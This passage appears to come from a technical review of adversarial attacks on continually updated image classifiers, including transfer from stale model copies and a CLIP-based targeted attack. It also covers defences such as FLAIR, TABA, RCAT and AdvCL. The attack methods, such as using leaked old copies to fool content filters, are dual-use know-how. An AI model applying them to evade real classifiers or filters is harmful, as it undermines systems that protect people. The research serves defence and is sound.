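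They used four learning methods, all of which keep some old images. iCaRL stores typical images of each class and replays them. ER-ACE and ER-AML also use replay, with loss functions meant to keep new classes from abruptly changing how the network represents old ones. GDumb keeps a memory balanced across classes. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) describes it as retraining the network from scratch on that memory at every update.

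The attack success rate from stage a to the final stage T is

ASR(a→T) = Σ 1[f_T(x) = y] · 1[f_T(x′_a) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f_T(x) = y]

Here x′_a is the image x with a perturbation computed on f_a, and 1[·] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over the test images of every class that the model had learned by stage a. Any wrong answer counts as a success, which makes this an untargeted attack. The budget was 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs. On Split-CIFAR100, the success rates against the final model were:

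| Method | FGSM, stage 1 | FGSM, stage 9 | FGSM, direct | AutoAttack, stage 1 | AutoAttack, stage 9 | AutoAttack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 69.7% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 64.8% | 66.3% | 92.8% |
| GDumb | 70.1% | 97.2% | 80.2% | 11.0% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| ER-ACE | 83.6% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 44.3% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| ER-AML | 73.2% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 27.3% | 37.5% | 83.5% |

With iCaRL, FGSM perturbations made with the stage 1 model succeeded against the final model 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a direct attack. (Kim and Lee attribute these figures to GDumb in their text but list them under iCaRL in their table.) An attacker whose copy of the model is nine updates old could therefore succeed with FGSM about five-sixths as often as one with the current model.

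However, the stage-1 rates cover only images from the first ten classes, while the direct rates cover all 100 classes. This may be why stage-1 perturbations seem to beat direct ones for ER-ACE, since the first ten classes could be easier to attack by the end of training. A direct attack on those ten classes alone would show how much less effective the old perturbations had become.

FGSM is also a lenient baseline, because an attacker who had the final model would use a stronger attack. AutoAttack run directly on that model succeeds on 84% to 97% of the images. The success rate of stage-1 FGSM is lower than AutoAttack's by about 3 points for ER-ACE, 10 for ER-AML, 23 for iCaRL and 27 for GDumb.

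Kim and Lee report that attacks made using copies of the model from later stages transfer better. On the photographs, FGSM attacks transfer steadily better with later copies only for iCaRL. For ER-AML, a copy from stage 1 is as useful to the attacker as a copy from stage 9.

AutoAttack is the strongest of the attacks when computed on the final model, but it usually transfers much worse than FGSM. With GDumb, AutoAttack's success rate from the copy saved at stage 1 is 11.0%, compared with 70.1% for FGSM. This is probably because AutoAttack returns the first example that fools the model it is attacking, whereas FGSM moves every pixel the full distance. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that perturbations averaging less than 2 brightness levels out of 255 fooled the network they came from but transferred poorly to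 others, while perturbations of about 23 levels transferred well. An example that only just crosses the old model's boundary may end up back on the correct side when the boundary shifts slightly. A tester who used only AutoAttack on old copies would therefore underestimate the risk from them.

The results on MNIST digits are harder to interpret. With iCaRL, FGSM attacks from stage 1 succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a direct attack. With the other three methods, FGSM attacks from stage 1 succeeded on only 2% to 9% of the images, but direct FGSM succeeded on only 13% to 16%, and direct AutoAttack on at most 19%. Such low rates for direct attacks are surprising for undefended networks and such a large budget, since FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended digit classifier far more often with a smaller budget. Kim and Lee don't explain the difference, so the low success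 rates of old attacks are weak evidence that updates protect a model from them.

### Similar models and steeper boundaries

Kim and Lee give two reasons why old perturbations carry over: successive versions of a model resemble each other, and later versions have steeper decision boundaries. A first-order approximation shows how these fit together. If δ is a perturbation computed on an old version, it changes the final model's loss by about

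L(θ_T, x + δ, y) − L(θ_T, x, y) ≈ ‖∇ₓL(θ_T, x, y)‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the old perturbation and the final model's gradient. If the two versions are similar, the angle tends to be small and the old perturbation still points in a harmful direction. If the final model's loss is steep, the gradient is long, and even a poorly aligned perturbation can do damage.

Kim and Lee compared the versions' parameters and used a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare their internal responses to the same images. On Split-MNIST, both measures of similarity rose as stage a came closer to the final stage, and so did the old attack's success rate as a fraction of the direct attack's. But each learning method gives only a few points, all in order of time, and anything else that changes steadily during training would show a similar correlation with the success rate.

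Research on separate networks offers less support than Kim and Lee suggest. They cite *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 image classifiers and found some general trends, but no link between CKA and transfer that held across networks and attacks. This isn't a strong objection, because the average similarity between networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Similarity between versions of one model may vary more widely.

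GDumb discards its old parameters at every update, yet stage-1 FGSM still fooled its final model on 70.1% of the photographs. This result is harder to explain by the idea that versions are similar because each inherits its parameters from the last. A shared architecture and overlapping training images may be enough for the attack to transfer. Transfer would also be easier if the code restarted training from the same random parameters each time, since Zheng and colleagues found weaker transfer between networks with different random starts.

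For the claim about steepness, Kim and Lee ran the transfer in both directions on Split-MNIST. They computed PGD perturbations on the stage-4 model and used them on the stage-5 model, and then did the reverse:

| Method | Stage 4 to stage 5 | Stage 5 to stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 94.1% | 84.3% |
| GDumb | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| ER-ACE | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| ER-AML | 12.7% | 9.4% |

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks work better in the forward direction. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to the model's growing complexity. They found that the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input and the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights both increased from stage to stage. They explain that the network has to draw finer boundaries to fit in more classes.

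Other work suggests the same. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, found that robust models lose their flat loss landscape when they learn new material. Klause and Bunzel found that transferred attacks succeeded more often against larger networks, averaging 87% for their most vulnerable large network and 68% for a compact one. However, their finding is about architecture size, which barely changes when a classifier learns a few more digits.

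Part of the asymmetry has simpler explanations. The stage-5 model chooses among ten digits and the stage-4 model among eight, so a perturbed image can be misclassified in more ways at stage 5. The loss gradient also tends to be larger on images that a network misclassifies. If the average gradient size included such images, it would rise as accuracy fell, even if the boundaries around correctly classified images stayed the same.

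### Robust training helps only partly

Kim and Lee then tested three robust training methods on Split-CIFAR100. TABA trains on mixtures of images near the decision boundary, while FLAIR and its variant FLAIR+ are designed to keep the loss flat around each image as the model learns. These methods lowered the attacks' success rates, but FGSM attacks from stage 9 still succeeded nearly half the time. The corresponding rates without a defence were 73% to 97%.

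Adversarial training leaves many attacks successful even on a fixed dataset, so Kim and Lee's result doesn't quite establish their conclusion that class-incremental models need defences designed for this threat. Even the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with only ten classes, misclassified over a third of the images under transfer attacks. Measuring how much of the remaining weakness comes from the updates would require training a network robustly on all 100 classes at once and attacking it in the same way.

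Adversarial training may also make old copies of a classifier more useful to an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers transferred better than those made on ordinary ones, and transferred best to other adversarially trained classifiers. The paper tested separate networks, not successive versions of one. If the same holds across updates, adversarial training at every stage would make each version harder to fool but also make any leaked copy a better source of attacks.

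### Why targeted attacks fail sooner

Liu and colleagues study attacks meant to produce one particular wrong answer, such as "bicycle" for every image. They leave out untargeted attacks because they think a large enough perturbation misleads class-incremental models anyway, which broadly agrees with Kim and Lee.

Liu and colleagues' attacker has only the first-stage model and no access to the training data, but knows the names of all the classes the model will learn. The attacker seeks a single perturbation that makes every later version of the model assign any image to a target class, which is one of the first ten. The perturbation budget is 32/255, four times Kim and Lee's. Liu and colleagues tested nine learning methods on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, again in ten stages of ten classes.

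An attack's score is the share of perturbed test images that the model assigns to the target class, averaged over all ten stages. MIFGSM, which adds momentum to iterated FGSM, averaged 21.6% on CIFAR-100 and 20.8% on ImageNet-100. Even these low scores overstate how well the attack works on later models, because the average includes the first-stage model, on which the attacker computed the perturbation. Perfect success on that model alone would add ten percentage points to the average.

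Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of old targeted attacks to what they call domain drift. When the model learns new classes, the regions it assigns to its old classes move, even if the old images look the same. A targeted perturbation pushes an image out of its own class's region and into the target's. After an update, the target region may lie in a different direction or farther away, so the perturbed image often lands in some other wrong class, or the perturbation becomes harmless noise.

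Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat so that the old model scores it 2 for "cat" and 3 for "truck", the target. An update adds the class "bus", and the new model keeps those two scores but gives "bus" 3.5. The targeted attack has failed, although the model is still wrong. Kim and Lee would count this as a success.

Forgetting can also defeat a targeted attack, because a model that has forgotten the target class rarely predicts it. With plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 26% over the stages and MIFGSM scored 7.3%. With PodNet, which trains each new version to reproduce the internal responses of the previous one, MIFGSM scored 44.2% on CIFAR-100 and 68.0% on ImageNet-100. Preserving old knowledge seems to have kept the attack effective. But iCaRL also uses the previous version's outputs as a guide, and MIFGSM scored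 only 17.9% against it.

### A perturbation built to last

SAE, the attack that Liu and colleagues propose, is designed to give the perturbation features of the target class that don't depend on one version of the classifier. It uses CLIP, a public model that was trained on many captioned images and represents pictures and phrases in a common space. SAE adjusts the perturbation so that it moves images towards the name of the target class in that space and away from the names of all other classes, including those the classifier hasn't learned yet. It also follows the gradients of the first-stage classifier, so that the perturbation works on the classifier under attack as well as in CLIP.

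The attacker optimises the perturbation on public images from unrelated classes. SAE first discards images that already resemble the target class, because they would make the signal less clear, and then randomly rotates, scales and shifts the rest. The idea is that a classifier that still recognises bicycles must still respond to the features that make something look like a bicycle, even if its decision boundaries have moved.

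On CIFAR-100, SAE averaged 50.1% and the best of the six existing attacks averaged 32.5%. On ImageNet-100, the averages were 29.7% and 20.8%. When Liu and colleagues left out the first-stage model, SAE averaged 35.5% and the existing attacks averaged below 7%. Without CLIP and the filtering, SAE scored 21.6% on CIFAR-100, so the old model's gradients alone do little to keep a targeted attack working.

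The attack's success depends heavily on the target class. Across five learning methods on CIFAR-100, its average success rate was 87% for "bicycle" and 77% for "skyscraper" but only 18% for "cloud". The average was below 50% for five of the ten targets in Liu and colleagues' table, although their text says it exceeds 50% for all of them. For "skyscraper", the success rate was still 54% at half the budget. With iCaRL, adversarial training reduced the success rate for that target from 71% to 41%, while clean accuracy dropped from 75% to 62%.

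### Any error or one particular error

When an image doesn't already belong to the target class, every successful targeted attack on it also counts as a successful untargeted attack. For the same perturbed images, the targeted success rate therefore can't exceed the untargeted rate, and it can fall much faster as the model changes. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also describes targeted attacks as strictly harder.

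The same gap appears between separate networks, with no updates involved. Liu, Chen and colleagues computed attacks on each of five ImageNet classifiers and tried them on the other four. The untargeted attacks caused errors on 61% to 95% of the images, while the targeted attacks produced the intended label at most 4% of the time. Of 100 targeted examples computed on one network, 57 made the commercial image-recognition service Clarifai return labels unrelated to the true one, but only two produced a label close to the target.

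Targeted attacks do work when they are made against the current model. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked models trained with seven continual-learning methods and found that they could easily make the models misclassify any class as any other class they chose. So old targeted attacks fail because they were made for an earlier version of the model, not because class-incremental models resist targeted attacks in general.

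A third study supports Kim and Lee on the simpler attacks. In *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, Bunzel and Schwarte (2025) used FGSM and PGD to attack a model that learned the CIFAR-10 classes in stages. Old adversarial examples remained largely effective, although their effectiveness rose or fell depending on how similar the new classes were to the old ones. It may rise because a similar new class adds another wrong answer close to the image. Adversarial training improved robustness against specific attacks by about 30% on average, but it lowered accuracy on clean images and risked overfitting to the adversarial examples used in training.

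The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks probably explains most of the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in other ways. On iCaRL trained on CIFAR-100, Kim and Lee's untargeted FGSM attack from stage 1 succeeded 69.7% of the time, while Liu and colleagues' targeted MIFGSM attack averaged 17.9%. The targeted attack had the larger budget, which should have helped it. But it was limited to one perturbation for all images, whereas Kim and Lee computed a separate one for each. Kim and Lee also counted only images that the final model classified correctly without the attack, while Liu and colleagues counted every test image.

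A cleaner test would use the same set of targeted perturbations from f_1 on every later version. At each stage, the tester would count the images assigned to the target class, to other wrong classes, and to the right class. If domain drift works as Liu and colleagues describe, many images should move from the target class to other wrong classes before any return to the right one.

The tester should also try attacks computed on several saved versions at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues computed targeted attacks on four networks together, and a fifth network gave the intended label for 11% to 46% of the images, up from at most 4% for attacks computed on one network. An attacker who had kept every release could do the same with the versions of one model, and might need neither CLIP nor a list of future classes.

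How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who only needs a content filter to misclassify an image can probably keep using an old copy of the filter for some time, while one who needs a specific label may have to obtain a newer copy. This distinction doesn't apply to a malware detector with two possible outputs, because its only possible error on a malicious file is to label it benign, which is what the attacker wants.

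## Keeping robustness while image classifiers are updated

A classifier trained to resist attacks on its first classes can lose much of that resistance after learning a few more, even if nobody tampers with the training.

### How new classes erode old robustness

Teaching a classifier new classes can make it less robust without making it less accurate. A network classifies a photograph of a cat correctly if the photograph lies on the right side of its decision boundary, but it resists attack only if every image within ε of the photograph lies on that side too. When the network learns to recognise dogs, the boundary around cats moves. If it moves to within ε of the photograph without crossing it, the network still recognises the cat, but an attacker can now fool it, and a test on clean images won't detect the loss of robustness.

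The obvious repair is to repeat adversarial training on cats, but the developer may have kept few images of them. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, measured the cost. They split CIFAR-10 into five stages of two classes and trained a residual network with replay of randomly stored old images. They then attacked the final network with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255:

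| Training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes at once | 91.8% | 79.3% | 50.9% |
| In stages, 5,120 stored images | 83.3% | 61.9% | 27.3% |
| In stages, 200 stored images | 48.8% | 28.2% | 17.9% |
| In stages, no stored images | 19.7% | 19.3% | 15.7% |

With about a tenth of the training set stored, adversarial training in stages reaches 78% of the clean accuracy of joint training but only 54% of its robust accuracy. A network that recognises only the last two classes, but does so perfectly, scores 20%, so the network without replay (bottom row) has forgotten almost everything from before the last stage. Storing 200 images raises robust accuracy by only about two points compared with no replay.

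Adversarial training also made the networks with replay forget more on clean images. Mi and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in accuracy on each earlier stage's classes, from its best value during training to its final value, averaged over those stages. With 200 stored images, adversarial training raised forgetting from 60.0 to 80.6 points.

The reason is the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The network gives each class a raw score, or logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For any class i other than the true one, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is its probability, p_i. A training step on a picture of a dog therefore pushes down the "cat" score in proportion to the probability the network gives "cat". An attack on the picture raises the probabilities of wrong classes, and early in a stage these are often old classes,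 because the network has learned them better than the new ones. If the clean picture gets a 10% probability of "cat" and the attacked one gets 60%, training on the attacked picture pushes the "cat" score down six times as hard.

Training on attacked versions of stored images has the opposite effect. An attacked image of a cat tends to look like one of the new classes, so training on it lowers the model's score for that new class. Mi and colleagues found that adversarial training on stored images alone reduced forgetting. Adversarial training on both stored and new images increased it, because there were too few stored images to offset the new ones.

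They also say that the small buffer makes the network overfit the few old images it has, which skews the gradients that adversarial training uses to build its attacks. In their measurements, the gradients of a network trained in stages pointed in different directions from those of a jointly trained one, and a larger buffer reduced the difference. They call this gradient obfuscation, a term that usually means gradients that mislead an attacker and make a model look more robust than it is. The difference in direction doesn't show that this happened, since two robust networks can have different gradients.

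The supplement to the 2025 conference version of *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* reports results for a network trained with 200 stored images and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The network kept 15.7% accuracy under PGD but only 7.6% under RayS, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. If both figures measure the same thing, the attack with less information did more damage, which is a standard warning sign of misleading gradients. A vision transformer trained with replay didn't show this pattern. Its accuracy was 18.1% under PGD and 17.7% under AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack.

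### Forgetting as an implicit attack on the weights

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of forgetting. Networks forget old data badly even after fully learning it, which a first-order approximation doesn't explain. In that approximation, an update raises the loss on old data when the old and new gradients conflict. But a network that has fully learned the old data is near a minimum of the old loss, where the old gradient is almost zero, so the approximation predicts little forgetting.

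The next term in the expansion depends on curvature. If Δ is the change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, then

L_old(θ + Δ) − L_old(θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

If a network has two weights, a and b, and an old loss of 50a² + 0.005b², the loss is lowest when both weights are zero. From there, moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by the same amount raises it by 0.00005. In a real network with millions of weights, only a tiny fraction of directions are steep, so a random update would mostly move the weights in other directions.

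Training on new data does not miss them. Peng and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions. They express the effect as a factor α:

increase in old loss ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · average curvature

For a random update, α is 1. In their experiments it was around 1,000, so training on new data did about a thousand times as much damage as a random change of the same size. They call this an implicit attack on old knowledge because the update follows the most fragile directions without anyone searching for them.

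They trace the alignment to the structure of the trained weights. Training tends to leave each weight matrix dominated by a few directions. Signals pass forward and gradients pass backward through these matrices, which concentrates both the new update and the steep directions of the old loss in the same small subspace. The alignment appeared even when a network moved from classifying images to classifying the sentiment of sentences, so similar data can't be the whole cause. The proof is narrower than the experiments, covering only the first step of new training in deep linear networks, with new data made by randomly rotating the old.

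Gradient projection methods remove the part of an update that would change the network's response to old inputs. Peng and colleagues found that this deals only with alignment from the forward pass, so they added backGP, which applies a similar projection to the backward pass. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, adding backGP to one gradient projection method cut forgetting from 9.0 to 0.9 points and raised final accuracy from 80.2% to 86.3%.

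The "attack" here changes weights rather than inputs, and the damage is to the loss on clean old data, so none of this measures adversarial robustness. The same expansion would apply to the adversarial loss near a minimum if that loss is smooth enough, so new training may well damage robustness along steep directions too. But a method that preserves clean predictions might not preserve the margin around them. Adding backGP to an adversarially trained classifier and attacking the final version would test whether it does.

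### FLAIR

Cho and colleagues studied robustness to altered inputs directly, building 16 baselines that combine adversarial training with ways of learning in stages. Some baselines only trained adversarially on whatever data was available. Others added distillation, in which the new network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, here the network from the previous stage. The rest took standard incremental learners, such as iCaRL, and trained them on attacked images.

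Most of these combinations led to heavy forgetting, which Cho and colleagues explain with the same mechanism as Mi and colleagues. The attack on a new image often raises the score of an old class. The classification loss then pushes that score down, while the distillation loss pulls it toward the previous network's score. Stronger attacks make this conflict worse.

FLAIR, their own method, separates the scores. Let x be a training image and x′ its attacked version, computed on the current network f_t. Write f_t^new and f_t^old for the network's outputs on the new and old classes. The loss is

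BCE(f_t^new(x′), y) + α · BCE(f_t^old(x′), f_{t−1}(x′)) + β · D(Δf_t, Δf_{t−1})

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. The first term trains the network on the new classes without directly lowering the scores of the old ones. The α term is the first distillation term, and it keeps the old classes' scores on attacked images close to those of the previous network.

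The β term is meant to preserve the flat loss landscape that robust networks tend to lose when they learn new classes. It compares how far each network's output moves under attack, Δf_t = f_t(x′) − f_t(x), using a measure of difference D such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small perturbation δ,

Δf_t ≈ ∇f_t(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_t(x)δ

where H_t is now the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Matching Δf_t to Δf_{t−1} therefore carries over information about slope and curvature without computing either.

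Suppose the attack lowers the previous network's score for "cat" from 2.0 to 1.8 and the new network's from 2.6 to 1.8. The scores match on the attacked image, so the α term adds no penalty. But the new network's score has dropped by 0.8, while the previous network's dropped by only 0.2. The β term, which ordinary distillation lacks, penalises this difference.

After the last stage, Cho and colleagues attacked the final networks with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255. They used five stages for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100. FLAIR+ is FLAIR with stronger data augmentation, meaning more varied random changes to the training images. Plain adversarial training appears here alongside adversarial versions of LwF-MC, which uses distillation without replay, and iCaRL:

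| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 19.0% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Adversarial LwF-MC | 0 | 40.2% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 27.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| FLAIR | 0 | 43.6% | 18.4% | 17.0% | 28.7% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| FLAIR+ | 0 | 44.2% | 22.4% | 20.5% | 29.5% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
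| Plain adversarial training | 2,000 | 52.7% | 24.3% | 23.9% | 19.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial iCaRL | 2,000 | 57.8% | 27.3% | 25.9% | 36.5% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.8% | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 13.5% |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.3% | 33.4% | 30.1% | 38.0% | 18.0% | 14.4% |

FLAIR and FLAIR+ have the best results in each setting, but the gain in robustness is small without replay. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training forgets nearly everything it learned before the last stage and still gets 16.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one percentage point below FLAIR. It resists attack well on two classes and fails on the other eight, while FLAIR remembers far more classes but is only weakly robust on them. Average robust accuracy does not show this difference, so evaluations should also report accuracy under attack for each stage's classes.

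A likely reason for the weak defence is that, without replay, both distillation terms use only images of new classes. If dogs are a new class and cats an old one, the terms keep the new network close to the old one around pictures of dogs, but this doesn't ensure that the two networks behave the same way around pictures of cats. With 2,000 stored images, PGD accuracy on earlier CIFAR-10 stages fell by an average of 12.1 points for FLAIR and 59.4 for plain adversarial training.

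The evidence that FLAIR preserves flatness is also indirect. For each class, Cho and colleagues compared the final network's input gradient with that of the network that had just learned the class. On CIFAR-10 without replay, the average distance between the two gradients was 1.64 for plain adversarial training, 0.96 for FLAIR without the β term and 0.58 for full FLAIR. Because a gradient can change direction without growing, this distance measures how much the landscape changed but not how steep it became. In the same setting, the two distillation parts gave PGD accuracies of 16.6% and 17.6% separately and 18.4% together. Data augmentation added another 4.0 points.

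Even with replay, incremental training remains much less robust than joint training. FLAIR+ reached 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, while the jointly trained network of Mi and colleagues reached 50.9% with the same architecture and attack budget.

### Which old images are worth storing

A developer who can store only a few hundred or a few thousand images has to choose which ones to keep. Mi and colleagues keep images that are hard to attack. During adversarial training, they count how many of the ten PGD steps end with the network misclassifying the image, and add the image to the buffer only if the count is below five. They reason that an easily attacked image lies near the current decision boundary and may not represent its class well.

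They pair this with an adjustment for the mechanism that makes adversarial training speed up forgetting. During training, they subtract a value v_i from the logit of each class i:

v_i = −log(n_i / Σ_j n_j) − α_i

Here n_i is the number of available images of class i and α_i is a tuning constant. In the second stage of CIFAR-10, for example, with 200 stored images, there are 100 images for each old class and 5,000 for each new one. Without α_i, the adjustment subtracts 4.6 from the old logits and 0.7 from the new ones. This divides the old classes' probabilities by 50 relative to the new ones, so training on attacked new images lowers the old scores much less. After training, the network makes predictions without the adjustment.

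With TRADES and 200 stored images, the adjustment alone raised clean accuracy by 15.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.9 points. Adding the selection rule raised robust accuracy by a further 1.2 points. The rule alone did not improve robustness, as PGD accuracy was 15.5% with it and 15.7% without it. On the vision transformer, the full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.7% to 30.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the largest gain in robust accuracy was 2.5 points.

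Mi and colleagues also tried adapting the attack to their defence by including the logit adjustment when computing perturbations. The adapted attack was weaker than the ordinary one. This is expected because the deployed network doesn't use the adjustment, so only the ordinary attack follows that network's gradients.

TABA seems to rest on the opposite advice. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, argue that images near the boundary matter most for robustness. They collect images whose attacked versions fooled the network in the previous pass over the data, then blend an old one with a new one:

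x̄ = λx_old + (1 − λ)x_new, with λ between 0.45 and 0.55

The labels get the same weights. The blends lie between an old class and a new one, and training on attacked versions of them is meant to hold the boundary in place. TABA stores 2,000 images and also uses the previous network for distillation. Bai and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack and the same 7-step PGD that they used in training. On CIFAR-10 in five stages, they report:

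| Method | Clean | 7-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial iCaRL | 60.4% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| The same, with boundary images in storage | 66.5% | 36.9% | 10.9% |
| The same, with ordinary blending of images | 47.0% | 33.1% | 20.4% |
| TABA | 66.0% | 38.4% | 19.7% |

Both methods leave boundary images out of the buffer. TABA fills its buffer with images close to the average of their class and uses boundary images only for blending. When Bai and colleagues put boundary images in the buffer, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.7% to 10.9%, which supports Mi and colleagues' choice to leave them out.

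TABA's gain from blending is harder to trust. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is about half its accuracy under PGD, so it is much less robust than the PGD test suggested. On CIFAR-100 in five stages, it beat adversarial iCaRL by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Cho and colleagues rebuilt TABA without access to the original code and found that blending hurt. On CIFAR-10, their version scored 40.5% on clean images and 18.5% under AutoAttack with blending (λ = 0.5), and 59.9% and 24.2% without it (λ = 0). Their adversarial iCaRL did better still under AutoAttack, at 25.9%, far above the 16.7% that Bai and colleagues report for theirs. A comparison with a weak baseline can make any addition look useful, and training details evidently matter more here than blending does.

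### A language model that stores no examples

AdvCL, a method from June 2026, keeps neither old examples nor old models. It belongs to a different field from image classification. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. The model learned six text tasks in turn, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, with 2,000 training examples for each. Training changed only a small set of added weights.

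For each task, AdvCL stores a prototype, a running average of the model's internal representation of that task's texts. It trains the model on ordinary attacks on the numerical embeddings of the input words, which smooths the model's behaviour around each text. It also trains on perturbations that push a text's representation towards the previous task's prototype, and this narrows the gap between tasks. A further penalty stops representations from clustering too tightly around the current prototype.

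Liu and colleagues tested robustness with five kinds of newly computed perturbations and averaged the results. After training on the last of the six tasks, average performance across all six was 37.5 with plain sequential training and 44.2 with AdvCL, on a scale that combines accuracy with a score for generated text. Forgetting under attack fell from 8.8 to 2.8 points. Training on ordinary embedding attacks, without AdvCL's other two parts, reached 43.2, so it accounts for most of the gain in performance. Training with AdvCL took about 37.5% more computation.

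The average doesn't measure worst-case performance. One of the five perturbations is random noise, and most of the others change embeddings directly, which a person typing text can't do. The result still suggests that smoothing can last through later updates without replay, at least when most of the model stays frozen. In an image classifier that retrains all its weights, later updates are more likely to undo the earlier smoothing.

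All four methods passed through tests that attacked the model as it stood after the last stage, so stale test attacks don't inflate their figures. They differ in what the developer has to keep:

| Method | What it keeps from earlier stages | Needs replay? | Attacks on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Previous network, optionally 2,000 images | No, but much better with it | 20-step PGD, AutoAttack |
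| Mi and colleagues | 200 to 5,120 images on CIFAR-10 | Yes | 20-step PGD, AutoAttack, RayS |
| TABA | Previous network and 2,000 images | Yes | 7-step PGD, AutoAttack |
| AdvCL | Task prototypes | No | Five kinds of perturbation, mostly to embeddings |

The tests don't cover attackers who compute perturbations on copies saved from earlier stages.

### When a more robust model fails on inputs the old one defended

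Developers often replace a whole model instead of teaching it new classes. The new version may have a better architecture and higher robust accuracy, and still fail on inputs that the old version defended. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these failures robustness negative flips. Over m test inputs, their rate is

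RNF = (1/m) Σ 1[f_old(x′_j) = y_j and f_new(x″_j) ≠ y_j]

where x′_j is an attack computed on the old model and x″_j a fresh attack on the new one. The measure therefore compares two models that each face their own attacks, and doesn't depend on whether old perturbations transfer.

One of their replacements, scaled down to 100 inputs and rounded, looks like this:

| | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
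|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resists | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Old model fails | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

Robust accuracy on 100 inputs rises from 58% to 59% after an update because the new model resists attacks on seven inputs where the old one failed, but fails on six where the old one resisted them. An attacker who can target only the new model succeeds on 41 inputs, while one who attacks every input both before and after the update succeeds at least once on 48. Frequent updates could keep giving such an attacker new chances even as average robustness improves.

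Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, and considered replacing each one with each of the others. Even when the new model was more robust on average, attacks succeeded against it on roughly 2% to 6% of test inputs where they had failed against the old one.

Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the new model f_src and fine-tunes it with this objective:

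min over f of Σᵢ max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of { γ L(yᵢ, f(x′)) + α D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β 1[f_old(x′) = yᵢ] D(f(x′), f_old(x′)) }

The three weights add up to 1, and D is half the squared distance between two models' logits. The γ term is ordinary adversarial training. The α term keeps the fine-tuned model close to the new model everywhere, to preserve the improvement that motivated the update. The β term pulls the fine-tuned model towards the old model, but only where the old model classifies the attacked input correctly.

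This last condition is looser than the definition of a defended input. It only requires the old model to be right on the one perturbation that training found, while an input is defended only if no perturbation within the budget succeeds. The β term can therefore pull the new model towards the old one near inputs that the old one didn't defend.

Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with two alternatives on the ten replacements with the most robustness negative flips among those that improved both clean and robust accuracy. Positive-congruent training (PCT) distils the old model on clean images, to prevent new errors on clean inputs. PCAT does the same on attacked images. They attacked each finished model with 50 steps of AutoPGD, one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack, on 2,000 test images. The average changes, in percentage points, compared with simply installing the new model, were:

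| Fine-tuning | Clean error | Negative flips on clean inputs | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| PCAT | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

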